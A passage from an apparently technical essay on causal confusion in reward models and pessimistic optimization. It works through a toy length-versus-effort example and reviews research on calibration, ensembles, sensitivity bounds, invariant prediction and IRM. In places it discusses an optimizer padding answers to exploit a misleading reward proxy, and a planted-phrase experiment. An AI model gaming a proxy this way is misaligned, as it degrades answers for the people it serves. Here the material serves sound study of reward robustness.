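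Another test by Sun and colleagues shows that the estimate measures how consistent the labels are. They reversed a growing share of the training labels. Uncertainty rose until half the labels were wrong, then fell as the model became confident in the reversed preference. They consider this correct behavior, since the labels had become consistent again. But a misleading feature can also produce consistent labels. In both the effort world and the length world, the longer of two answers wins 74 percent of the time when they differ by 2 units. Training on comparisons from either world would therefore give the same means and uncertainties.

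The overlap formula can also make an answer look more certain because its score is extreme. If an answer's mean reward is 6 points above the others and σ stays at 1, the overlap is only 0.01. This weakness matters less once the whole policy has moved, because Sun and colleagues compare each answer with other recent ones, which would then have high scores too.

### Planted phrases and calibration

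In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a misleading feature directly by planting one. In the training data, they added "Sorry, I can't help you with that" to the start of the preferred answers for harmlessness comparisons, and "Sure" for helpfulness comparisons. In the test data, they put the phrases on the worse answers instead. They report that calibrated reward models stayed more accurate than uncalibrated ones.

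Calibration usually means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. A reward model calibrated in this sense would still rely on the phrase, because the phrase predicts the training labels. Balashankar and colleagues use the word differently. They draw 100 answers to the same prompt from the starting policy and replace a new answer's reward with the share of them that it outscores, counting ties as half. An answer that beats 90 of them and loses to the other 10 gets 0.90.

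These ranks keep the order of the original scores. If the phrase raises a bad answer's score above a good one's, the bad answer's rank cannot be lower than the good one's. The improvement must therefore come from something other than the definition of the ranks, such as how the ranks are approximated or how the calibrated model is trained. Ranks do limit what an optimizer can gain from an extreme score, since no answer can rank above 1.

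With 100 reference answers, the method's confidence bound places the estimated ranks within about 0.14 of the exact ones with 95 percent probability. More reference answers would narrow this margin, but even the exact ranks are based on the reward model's preferences, whatever the reason for them.

### Ensembles that learn to disagree

The members of an ordinary ensemble tend to learn the same easy feature, even when another would fit the training data equally well. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. It can classify them perfectly by recognizing either the animal or the background. A picture of a cow in the desert would distinguish the two solutions, but the training data contain none.

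Their method trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which must predict the training labels correctly. The training also pushes the heads' predictions toward statistical independence on a second, unlabeled set of pictures from the setting where the classifier will work. Rewarding opposite answers would not be enough, because a head that always contradicts another can rely on the same feature. The researchers then ask for labels on the pictures where the heads disagree most and keep the head that gets the most right.

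When a misleading feature matched the training labels perfectly, four such labels gave better results than two other methods achieved with 128. Lee and colleagues tested classifiers, not reward models, but the idea carries over to pessimistic optimization. Suppose one member of an ensemble models the effort world and another models the length world. For setting L = 2, they predict −0.4 and 1.6. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the mean minus the standard deviation is −0.81. This is below 0, the value of ordinary length, so the optimizer would leave the answers at that length.

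However, training heads to disagree would not produce these two members from recorded lengths and values. With enough data, any head that predicts value accurately from length must return about 0.8L, and Lee and colleagues state that their heads will not differ when only one function achieves a low training loss. The two worlds differ only in what happens when someone sets the length, and the heads receive no input that indicates whether someone has set it.

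A confidence bound is more likely to catch the mistake if the reward model reads the full text. One head might then score answers by their number of facts and another by their number of words, and both would fit the data as long as the two numbers rise together. The heads would disagree on answers with many words and few facts, so the developer also needs unlabeled answers of this kind. An optimized policy may produce them by padding its answers, and a penalty for disagreement would then lower their scores. De Haan and colleagues obtained their rival hypotheses more directly, by training a policy for every possible list of causes, but they still needed trial episodes or expert answers to choose among them.

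### Finding the rare counterexamples

Disagreement can also help when the training data contain the decisive examples but too few of them. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They used Conservative Q-Learning, a pessimistic algorithm that lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in its training data. In a simple traffic simulation, a yellow tile flashed whenever the car in front had stopped. An agent that followed the tile and ignored the traffic light would choose the best action in 98 percent of the recorded situations. The algorithm's pessimism gave little protection, because following the tile mostly means repeating recorded actions in familiar situations. The agent needed four times as many training steps to learn the right behavior when the tile was visible.

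Gupta and colleagues then trained the agent more often on examples where the members of an ensemble disagreed more about the advantage of an action. If 2 percent of the examples contradict the tile and the members disagree ten times as much about them as about the rest, those examples make up 17 percent of the training draws. With this sampling, the agent learned about as fast as it had without the tile.

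In a maze task, the goal was in the top right corner in 6,000 episodes and at a random position in 200. Sampling by disagreement matched ordinary sampling's best result in half the steps, although the final results were similar. Scores on a test with the same mix of mazes as the training data would have leveled off early, since nearly all the goals would be in that corner.

The gain was larger in the Atari racing game Enduro, with the previous action displayed on the screen. The final reward was about 40 percent higher than with ordinary sampling, and agents that used only 70 percent of the data still did better than agents trained on all of it with ordinary sampling. But Gupta and colleagues had tried 20 Atari games and found that the display caused this kind of confusion in only a few. The method also depends on a good ensemble, and agents learned faster when ten networks chose the examples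 than when three did.

In all three tasks, the records contained examples that contradicted the misleading cue, so sampling those examples more often could correct the mistake. Records from the effort world contain no such examples. Apart from noise, each long answer has the value its length predicts, so sampling certain answers more often would not show the effect of padding.

### Inside and outside the support

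The novelty penalty protects against a causal mistake only temporarily. If the team in the effort world collects many more long answers from diligent writers, the penalty on long answers will shrink, but the proxy will still be wrong about padding, which lowers an answer's value. If the team instead pads answers itself and has readers rate the results, the new data will also cover longer answers, but they will show the effect of padding and so correct the proxy.

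| Causal link | Where the option lies | What the bound does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Inside the support | Narrows around the true value, so pessimism avoids options that only look good by luck | Two recipes with different numbers of tasters |
| Sound | Outside the support | Widens if the uncertainty term responds to novelty, so pessimism may reject a good option | A correct solution in an unusual style |
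| Mistaken | Inside the support | Narrows around the wrong value, unless the ensemble contains a rival hypothesis that also fits the data | An answer in the effort world that someone has padded by 2 units |
| Mistaken | Outside the support | Widens unless all members extrapolate alike or the novelty score misses the change, so pessimism may avoid the option while the proxy stays wrong | A robot arm that spins faster than in any recorded run |

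## Can the bound be widened to allow for hidden causes?

An ensemble can warn of a causal mistake when one of its members represents the true causal structure. An ordinary confidence interval leaves that structure out because it covers only the values a quantity could have if the fitted model's assumptions hold, and these usually include the assumption that no hidden cause affects both the proxy's inputs and the goal. Researchers can drop this assumption and widen the interval to cover more possible worlds. The effort world and the length world, for example, produce the same data, with a fitted slope of 0.8. In the effort world that slope comes from hidden effort and the causal slope is −0.2, while in the length world the causal slope is 0.8. A bound that allows for both worlds must be wider, and how much wider depends on assumptions that the data cannot check.

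### Averaging over causal hypotheses

Suppose that a Bayesian gives each world a probability of one half. Recorded lengths and values never change these probabilities. Making an answer 2 units longer than usual changes its value by −0.4 in the effort world and by 1.6 in the length world, and the expected value is

0.5 · (−0.4) + 0.5 · 1.6 = 0.6

The Bayesian can take as her lower bound the highest number that the true value has at most a 5 percent chance of falling below. This bound is −0.4 at any sample size. She will lengthen the answers if she goes by the expected value, but not if she goes by the lower bound.

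Both results depend on the prior. If the effort world had a probability of 4 percent, the lower bound would rise to 1.6. The expected value turns negative only if that probability is above 80 percent.

In *Using Expected Utility for Good(hart)*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) argues that ordinary expected-utility maximization can cope with Goodhart's law if the agent accounts for all its uncertainty about the true goal. In the length example, this makes lengthening a reasonable bet, since it gains 1.6 or loses 0.4 with equal probability. But the approach works only if the agent's prior gives the true hypothesis a sensible probability. The same data are also compatible with a much stronger hidden cause and a causal slope of about −7.8, which would put the value of setting L = 2 at −15.6. If the agent gives this third hypothesis a probability of 10 percent and divides the rest equally between the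 other two, the expected value falls from 0.6 to −1.02. An agent that never considered the third hypothesis would still calculate 0.6 and would not notice the omission.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, 2020) turns the lower bound into a complete decision rule. Its idealized agent keeps a set of world models and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. One parameter controls the size of the set. If the set includes both worlds, the agent expects −0.4 from the longer answers and rejects them.

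A pessimistic agent explores little, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand decisions to a mentor, such as a human. They prove that the agent's performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, while its probability of asking for help goes to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. These results require the true environment to be among the agent's models. The agent also acts and observes the results, so it can collect evidence that the team can't get from its recorded answers.

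### Bounds that assume almost nothing

Partial identification, an approach associated with the economist Charles Manski, does not require a probability for each world, as the Bayesian approach does. The analyst reports the full range of values that a causal quantity could have across the worlds that fit the data and the stated assumptions. Hruza, Morzywołek and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules*, stress that this range, unlike a confidence interval, keeps its width even if the analyst knows the exact distribution of the recorded data.

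Suppose half of a forum's answers are long and half are short, and readers find 80 percent of the long ones and 50 percent of the short ones useful. If all the answers were long, the half that is already long would contribute 40 percentage points to the share that is useful. Nobody has seen long versions of the other half, so they could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points. The total would therefore lie between 40 and 90 percent. By the same reasoning, it would lie between 25 and 75 percent if all the answers were short.

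The effect of length is then somewhere between −35 and +65 percentage points. For two options and a yes-or-no outcome, this kind of range is always 100 points wide and includes zero. Manski's 1990 bounds assume only that the outcome has a lowest and a highest possible value. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) describes them as too conservative to show whether one action is better than another.

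### Limiting the strength of the hidden cause

Sensitivity analysis adds an assumption about how strong the hidden cause can be. The analyst starts with no hidden cause, raises the limit step by step and watches when the conclusion changes. In the length example, the limit can apply directly to the bias of the slope. With 10,000 answers, the slope's standard error is 0.012, so the lower end of its 95 percent interval is 0.776. The analyst then subtracts the largest bias she considers possible:

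| Allowed bias | Lower bound on the causal slope | Pessimistic choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.776 | Lengthen |
| 0.5 | 0.276 | Lengthen |
| 1.0 | −0.224 | Leave the length alone |

The true bias in the effort world is 1.0, which is effort's effect on value (2) times the average rise in effort per unit of length (0.5). An analyst who allows for only 0.5 in effect assumes that effort matters half as much as it does. In the length world, the true bias is 0, and an analyst who allowed for 1.0 would give up a real improvement. The analyst cannot tell from the data which allowance is right.

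A wider interval also cannot show that answers should get shorter. With an allowance of 1.0 in both directions, the interval for the slope runs from −0.224 to 1.824. The interval contains 0.8 whatever the allowance, so it never lies entirely below zero. Widening it can prevent the harm from padding, but finding the better policy in the effort world requires other information.

For choices between distinct actions, researchers often use a limit called Γ (gamma), which the statistician Paul Rosenbaum introduced. Rosenbaum assumed that if two cases look the same in the records but differ in some hidden respect, the odds of choosing a given action in one are at most Γ times the odds in the other. If Γ = 1, hidden factors have no influence on the choice. The related marginal sensitivity model compares the odds in each case with the overall odds among cases that look the same.

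In the forum example, the overall odds of a long answer are even. Under the marginal model, Γ = 2 means that each writer's probability of writing a long answer is between one third and two thirds. A recorded long answer therefore stands for between 1.5 and 3 answers, instead of exactly 2. In the worst case for length, every useless long answer stands for 3. These make up 20 percent of the long answers, so they represent 0.2 · 3/2 = 30 percent of the total, which leaves 70 percent useful. The same calculation for other limits gives:

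| Γ | Lowest useful share if all answers were long | Highest useful share if all were short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 70% | 62.5% |
| 2.5 | 65% | 65% |
| 4 | 50% | 68.8% |
| No limit | 40% | 75% |

The evidence favors long answers for any Γ below 2.5. Rosenbaum calls a turning point like this the design sensitivity. Reporting it lets readers judge whether hidden factors could be that strong. Namkoong and colleagues recommend putting that question to the people who made the recorded decisions, such as the doctors who treated the patients.

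### Learning a policy for the worst case

An optimizer can also search for the policy that does best under the worst hidden cause that Γ permits. Kallus and Zhou proposed such a method in 2018 and extended it in 2021. It compares each new policy with a baseline, such as the usual treatment, and searches for the one with the largest worst-case improvement. In the forum example, 65 percent of the answers are currently useful. Once Γ exceeds 2.5, making every answer long is no longer guaranteed to improve on that, so the method would keep the current policy.

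Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, instead calculate the worst-case value of each policy directly. Their bound is sharp, which means that no tighter bound is valid under the same assumptions. They also construct an estimator with the lowest possible variance among unbiased ones. In simulated data with two treatments and a hidden factor of known strength, they measured how much each method improved on choosing treatments at random:

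| True Γ | Standard method, no hidden causes allowed | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

With weak confounding, the robust methods' caution did more harm than good. As the hidden factor grew stronger, the standard method lost nearly all its advantage over random treatment. Both robust methods used the correct Γ, which an analyst wouldn't normally know. In a separate test with a true Γ of 7, Hess and colleagues' method still improved on the standard one when they set Γ to 100. Kallus and Zhou's method soon returned to the baseline as the Γ setting increased.

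The two methods behave differently at large Γ because they compare different things. With no limit on Γ, a rule that compares worst cases in the forum example prefers all long answers to all short ones, because 40 percent is more than 25, even though long answers might be worse than the current mixture. A pessimistic choice among new policies can therefore work well on average without being guaranteed to improve on current practice.

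Hess and colleagues also used data from a randomized stroke trial with four treatments. They removed 60 percent of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60 percent of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure. Then they deleted the blood pressure readings, which created a hidden confounder. Their method did best at Γ = 24 and poorly at very small values of Γ. They could compare these settings because the original trial assigned treatments at random, but someone with only the altered records could not have done so.

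### When hidden causes affect many decisions

Even a weak hidden cause can have a large effect if it influences a whole series of decisions. Namkoong and colleagues demonstrate this with a case in which the actions do nothing at all. A hidden coin toss decides whether an episode will succeed. With Γ = 2, whoever makes the recorded decisions chooses action 1 about 59 percent of the time in episodes that will succeed and 41 percent of the time in the others. An analyst then estimates how often episodes would succeed if the action were always 1:

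| Number of decisions | Estimated success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 50% |
| 5 | 85% | 50% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

Each choice of action 1 is weak evidence that the coin came up for success, and ten together are strong evidence. In the estimate, this whole association between the actions and success counts as an effect of the actions. A bound that allows for hidden causes at every step has to be correspondingly wide.

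Namkoong and colleagues therefore assume that the hidden cause affects only one decision, and that the analyst knows which one. Their example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Unrecorded illnesses may affect whether a patient gets antibiotics on arrival, while later treatment follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. In a simulation with a true Γ of 5, they compared two treatment policies that differed only in this first decision. Their bound correctly favored giving antibiotics up to Γ = 5.6, so it was still useful at the true strength of confounding. A simpler bound, which just scales the estimated returns up or down by Γ, could not separate the policies beyond Γ = 1.75. But their result relies on the assumption that no hidden causes affected later decisions.

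### Subtracting the disagreement between worlds

Pace and colleagues do not set a limit on the hidden cause. Their algorithm estimates delphic uncertainty, the variance across causal models that all reproduce the recorded data, in three steps:

1. Train several world models on the records. Each has its own hidden variable, a model of how that variable affects the recorded decisions, and a model of how it affects the outcomes. The world models differ in their architecture and in the distribution they assume for the hidden variable.
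2. In each world, estimate the value of every action under the new policy by reweighting the recorded decisions and averaging over the hidden variable.
3. Calculate the variance of these estimates across worlds, multiply it by λ and subtract the result from the value that the learning algorithm is aiming for.

Each part of a world model is itself a small ensemble, which lets the researchers separate delphic uncertainty from aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, they hid whether patients had diabetes. More data reduced epistemic uncertainty but not delphic uncertainty, which grew with the influence of diabetes on the recorded treatments. Delphic uncertainty was highest for vasopressors, which raise blood pressure and were the only treatment whose results depended on diabetes.

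They then used the records of more than 33,000 stays in intensive care and hid up to 14 variables that affect treatment. Here Γ is the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same treatment in two hidden groups. The scores are estimates of treatment success, for which the researchers used the hidden variables again:

| Hidden variables | Γ | Conservative Q-Learning | With delphic penalty |
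|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Respiratory diagnosis | 4.4 | 65.9 | 64.7 |
| Weight | 8.3 | 65.4 | 66.3 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

The margins of error are about 1 point, so the penalty made a clear difference only in the last two rows. Six clinicians who compared the policies' actions without knowing which policy chose them also favored the method.

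The method depends on which worlds are sampled. Pace and colleagues train only some of the worlds that fit the data, and report that this was enough in practice. If all the trained worlds resembled the length world, their disagreement would be close to zero and the penalty would not protect against padding.

Even when the sample includes the effort world, the size of λ matters. With the two worlds weighted equally, the estimates for an answer of length L are −0.2L and 0.8L, with variance L²/4. An optimizer that maximizes 0.8L − λ · L²/4 chooses L = 1.6/λ, so at λ = 4 it still lengthens answers by 0.4 units. The variance penalty, like a novelty penalty, grows with the square of the change, so it hardly affects small steps in the wrong direction. Subtracting a large enough multiple of the standard deviation, which is L/2 here, would stop the lengthening.

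### Recovering the effect from other variables

Other methods avoid the wide interval by measuring something related to the hidden cause. Suppose that the team records the time W that each writer spent and the number of drafts Z, and that each equals effort plus its own independent noise. W alone only brings the length coefficient down to about 0.47, but the two measurements together can correct it. In the effort world,

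mean(V | L, Z) = 2 · mean(W | L, Z) − 0.2L

because W equals effort on average. The team first predicts W from L and Z, then fits V to L and the predicted W. With enough data, the coefficient on length approaches the correct −0.2. The expression 2W − 0.2L is a simple bridge function, a function of recorded variables that takes the place of the hidden one. Its average with L set to 2 is −0.4, the correct causal value.

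Lu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders*, apply this idea to sequences of decisions in which a hidden state affects both the recorded actions and their results. In the simplest case, the previous and current observations serve as the two measurements. The algorithm constructs a confidence region for the bridge functions and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value within it. They prove that the loss relative to the best policy shrinks as 1/√n if the data cover that best policy. The bridge functions correct for the hidden state, while pessimism accounts for limited data and for the difference between the policy that produced the data and the new one.

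This works only if the measurements have the right causal connections and vary enough with the hidden state. Suppose long answers also take longer to type, so W equals effort plus 0.5L plus noise. The same procedure's estimate of the length coefficient would now approach −1.2, which would put the value of setting L = 2 at −2.4. More data would narrow the interval around this wrong number, just as it did around 1.6. This violation would exaggerate the harm from padding, but others could hide that harm.

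An instrument is a variable that affects the action, is unrelated to the hidden cause, and affects the outcome only through the action. For example, the forum could show a larger text box to randomly chosen writers. If the larger box makes answers 0.5 units longer and lowers their average value by 0.1, the effect of length is −0.1/0.5 = −0.2 per unit, assuming that effects are linear. Without such an assumption, an instrument usually only narrows the range of possible effects. Hruza and colleagues use these ranges to choose among several treatments and prove that narrower ranges reduce the possible gap between their rule's worst-case loss and its true loss. If the larger box also encouraged writers to try harder, ranges based on it would no longer be valid.

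Sometimes no single dataset contains enough of these variables. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines datasets from several settings to estimate effects in a new one, using instruments and measurements related to the hidden cause. It then optimizes against the worst case within the statistical uncertainty. The analyst must know which causal mechanisms are the same in the old and new settings. If the analyst is wrong about this, the worst-case optimization does not correct the error.

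### What caution costs

A team that doesn't trust any of these assumptions can still choose a very large allowance for hidden causes. This will protect it from padding, but the team will also reject most changes that would help, including longer answers in the length world. If it treats every feature of an answer this way, the optimized policy will hardly differ from the starting one.

Hruza and colleagues use a less cautious rule, which minimizes the largest possible loss compared with the best option. In the length example, leaving answers alone could forgo a gain of 1.6, while lengthening them by 2 units could lose at most 0.4. A team using this rule would lengthen the answers, whereas a team comparing lower bounds would leave them alone. Lengthening is wrong in the effort world and right in the length world. If the team also considered the world with a slope of −7.8, lengthening could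 lose 15.6, far more than the 1.6 it might gain in the length world.

The alternative is to fund experiments where hidden causes could bias the estimate most. *Learning What to Learn* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2025) develops a way to choose these experiments without specifying a limit on the bias. For each plan, the method divides the variance and the worst-case squared bias by their lowest possible values. It then chooses the plan whose larger ratio is smallest.

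Suppose a proposed change makes answers 2 units longer and adds one list, and the team can test only one of these effects. It has to estimate the other from recorded data, with an unknown bias of up to B per unit or list. Testing length leaves a bias of up to B from the list. Testing lists leaves a bias of up to 2B from length, which is four times as large when squared, whatever B is. Suppose the length test also has three times the variance of the list test. Dividing each test's variance and maximum squared bias by the lower of the two tests' values gives ratios of 3 and 1 for the length test, and 1 and 4 for the list test. The team should test length because its larger ratio is 3 rather than 4. Epanomeritakis and Viviano designed this method for economic programs such as cash transfers. It assumes that the experiment measures its own effect without bias and that the researchers know how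 the separate effects combine.

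## Can invariance across environments reveal the mistake?

A team that cannot run an experiment may still have records from several places, such as two websites whose writers have different habits. A causal relation usually stays the same when other parts of the system change, while a correlation that comes from a hidden cause often changes with them. If length predicts value differently on the two sites, the team has reason to suspect that the correlation is not causal, even though neither site's data show a problem on their own.

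### A second website

Suppose that the team's answers so far come from site A. On site B, writers put in the same effort, but for reasons unrelated to effort, some are wordier and others terser. In the effort world, this raises the variance s of the noise in length from 1 to 3 and leaves everything else as it was. Effort then explains a smaller share of the variation in length, 1/(1 + s), and the fitted slope approaches

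slope = 2/(1 + s) − 0.2

The slope is 0.8 on site A and 0.3 on site B. With only a hundred answers from each site, this difference is already about three standard errors. The same change in habits has other results if length really raises value (the length world) or if value raises length (the forum world):

| World | Slope on site A | Slope on site B | Causal slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort world | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
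| Length world | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Forum world | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

No amount of data from site A could distinguish these worlds. If the team now requires a linear predictor that needs no correction on either site, the predictor has to ignore length in the effort world, because any nonzero slope is wrong on at least one site. Changing an answer's length then doesn't change its predicted value, so an optimizer that uses this predictor avoids the loss of 0.4 from padding answers but also misses the gain from shortening them.

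### Testing every set of possible causes

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, made this idea into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction. The analyst divides the data into environments, which are groups of records from different conditions, and chooses a target variable. The procedure then has three steps:

1. For every possible set of inputs, including the empty set, fit the target to those inputs. Test whether the coefficients and the variance of the errors are the same in all environments.
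2. Keep the sets that pass, and report as causes only the inputs that belong to all of them.
3. For each coefficient, combine the confidence intervals from all the sets that passed.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5 percent of the time, there is at least a 95 percent probability that the reported inputs are all real causes. This is because the true set of causes passes its test at least that often, and when it does, an input that isn't a cause can't belong to every set that passed. The combined intervals contain the true coefficients at least 90 percent of the time. The analyst doesn't need to know which variables differ between environments. But these guarantees assume that the environment does not act on the target directly and, in the basic version, that relations are linear and no hidden variable affects both the inputs and the target.

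Peters and colleagues simulated 100 kinds of systems a thousand times each. Their procedure reported a false cause in at most about 5 percent of cases, while every other method had error rates of 40 percent or more in some systems. Because their procedure is conservative, it was the best at finding the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 systems, compared with 54 for the most successful alternative.

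When the environments do not differ, the empty set passes and the procedure reports no causes. An ordinary confidence interval from the same data would narrow around 0.8.

The effort world violates the assumption about hidden variables. With data from sites A and B, the procedure rejects the set containing length because the slopes differ. The empty set requires value to have the same distribution on both sites, which is nearly true, since its variance is 4.28 on site A and 4.36 on site B. The procedure would need roughly 90,000 answers per site to detect this difference reliably. With fewer, it usually reports no causes and gives an interval for the slope containing only 0, although the true slope is −0.2. With more, it rejects every set, and the analyst can conclude that some assumption is wrong.

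### Recovering the slope when effort is hidden

Peters and colleagues also describe a version that allows for hidden causes. It searches for a slope γ such that V − γL has the same distribution in every environment, though V − γL may correlate with length. In the effort world, V + 0.2L equals 2E plus noise, and the writers' habits affect neither. With any other slope, V − γL still contains some of the noise in length, and its variances on the two sites differ by 2(γ + 0.2)². They prove that this condition identifies the causal coefficients if the environments differ only in independent noise added to the inputs.

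In that case, there is also a simple way to calculate the slope. The covariance of length and value is 1.6 on site A and 1.2 on site B, and the variance of length is 2 and 4. Effort contributes the same amount to both covariances, so it cancels out of the difference:

(1.2 − 1.6) / (4 − 2) = −0.2

With 10,000 answers from each site, the result would typically be −0.2 ± 0.06. This is a valid interval for the causal slope, and the team gets it without setting the length of any answer.

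However, the calculation depends on what differs between the sites. Suppose that writers on site B have the same habits as those on site A, but their effort varies more, with a variance of 3. The covariance on site B is then 5.2 and the variance of length is again 4:

(5.2 − 1.6) / (4 − 2) = 1.8

This slope is even further from the truth than 0.8. The fitted slopes, 0.8 and 1.3, show that something is wrong, but not whether the sites differ in habits or in effort.

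### Training a network to find stable features

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of candidate inputs, and each additional input doubles the number of sets to test. This is impractical for images or text. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed training a neural network to find stable features itself. The ideal version of invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation of the input on which the same final predictor is optimal in every environment. Because this is hard to compute, the practical version minimizes

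sum over environments of [loss(f) + λ · (slope of loss(w · f) at w = 1)²]

Here f is the network's prediction and w is a number that multiplies it. The squared term is zero if scaling the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. In the effort world, ordinary training on equal amounts of data from sites A and B gives a slope of 0.47. A larger slope would fit site A better and a smaller one would fit site B better, so the penalty is positive at both sites. As λ grows, the fitted slope shrinks toward zero.

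Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on colored images of handwritten digits. The network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but the researchers flipped the labels of 25 percent of the images, so a network that recognized every digit would match only 75 percent of the labels. They then colored each image red or green. The color matched the label in 80 percent of the images in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, but in only 10 percent of the test images.

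| | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Someone who compared lower confidence bounds on training accuracy would choose the network that does worse than guessing on the test images. IRM largely avoided relying on color because the link between color and label varied across environments, while the link between digit and label did not. It could do this only because the digit is visible in the image. In the effort world, length is the only feature recorded, so IRM can only discard it. A reward model that reads the whole answer may find traces of effort, such as the number of facts.

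### When the comparison gives a false all-clear

Suppose sites A and B differ only in that readers on site B rate less consistently. This adds noise to value but does not change its relation to length, so the slope is 0.8 on both sites. Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately allow the noise in the target to differ between environments, because this noise does not affect the best prediction. IRM therefore keeps the slope of 0.8, and an optimizer pads its answers. Invariant causal prediction is safer here because it also compares the variance of the errors, so it rejects both the empty set and the set containing length.

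A poor choice of environments can mislead invariant causal prediction too. Suppose the team has data only from site A and puts answers of below-average length in one environment and the rest in the other. The slope is 0.8 in both and the errors have the same variance, so length passes the test. The empty set fails because the average value is −0.90 among the short answers and 0.90 among the long ones. The procedure then reports that length is a cause, with an interval that narrows around 0.8. Peters and colleagues exclude such cases in their version for hidden causes by requiring that the division into environments not depend on the hidden variables. Sorting by length breaks this rule because length depends on effort.

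### How many environments are enough?

When many features vary across sites, some combination of them can look stable by chance. Suppose that on site A, good answers exceed bad ones by 3 units in length and by 1 unit in their use of lists, while on site B the differences are 1 and 3. Neither feature is stable, but their sum separates good from bad answers by 4 units on both sites. A reward model that uses the sum will pass a comparison of the two sites and fail on a site where good answers are short and plain. A third site with differences of 1 and 1 would reveal the mistake, because the sum would separate good from bad answers by only 2 units there.

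*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a general version of this result for a model in which features depend linearly on the label. IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training environments than dimensions of changing features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses the changing features satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training loss than the right one, so IRM selects it. A text can have hundreds of changing features, and few teams have that many distinct environments.

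Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for nonlinear models is more pessimistic. They construct a predictor that ignores the changing features on almost all training examples but uses them everywhere else. With 200 dimensions of changing features, it could use them on as few as one training example in 70 billion, so the invariance penalty would be tiny. In an environment far enough from all the training environments, the predictor behaves almost exactly like one from ordinary training. If the correlations reverse there, it is nearly always wrong. They prove that such predictors exist and argue that the objective will often favor them, but they don't prove that training finds them.

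*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem that occurs even with unlimited data and just two inputs. The colored images were reduced to one bit for the digit and one for the color. The digit matched the label 90 percent of the time in every environment. The color matched it 80 and 75 percent of the time in the two training environments and 10 percent in the test environment.

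| Predictor | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Uses only the digit | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.28 |
| IRM, practical version with the strictest penalty | 0.38 |
| Always predicts zero | 0.50 |

The practical version did worse than ordinary training because its penalty checks only whether rescaling all predictions together would help. A predictor can pass this check even if its predictions are too high for some combinations of digit and color and too low for others. Adding any number of environments in which the color matches the label more than 72 percent of the time would not change the result.

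Kamath and colleagues found a smaller problem when they used real networks and images. IRM and ordinary training did about equally well in this case, and IRM was clearly better on the original task. They also point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings using the test environment, which makes the original experiment's 66.9 percent optimistic. How the researcher defines the environments also matters. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that IRM did no better than ordinary training with either of two ways of dividing another set of colored digits into environments.

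### Larger tests and later methods

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight specialized methods, including IRM, on seven collections of images. They trained 45,900 networks, each time holding out one environment for testing, and gave every method the same number of attempts to find good settings. When carefully tuned, ordinary training matched or beat the specialized methods. It also beat the best published results on four of the collections, although a larger network probably contributed to some of those gains.

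These results are limited evidence about misleading proxies. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the relation between image and label changes between environments only in the colored digits. In the other collections, the main change is in the kind of image, for example from photographs to drawings, so a method designed to discard unstable correlations has little to discard.

Someone has to choose λ, and with the colored digits, a network that relies on the color would score better on held-out data from the training environments than one that ignores it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

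Researchers have since tried to repair the objective and to determine when it helps. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes an alternative to IRM called MRI. On one colored-digits task, the test loss was 0.73 for ordinary training, 0.47 for IRM, 0.29 for MRI and 0.24 for an ideal predictor, using the better of two optimization procedures for IRM and MRI. On another task, MRI's advantage was smaller, with a loss of 0.64 against IRM's 0.69, which is what a network gets by answering "50 percent" every time. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) varies the causal structure of the colored digits, with one version in which the color depends on the label and another in which the two share a hidden source of noise. Kamath and colleagues summarize a related argument that IRM can do better than ordinary training only if the inputs in different environments overlap substantially.

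### Changing one feature of the same answer

A more direct requirement is that a score should stay the same when someone changes only an irrelevant feature of an answer. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) calls this counterfactual invariance. If X(z) is the answer as it would be with the feature set to z, the score f must satisfy

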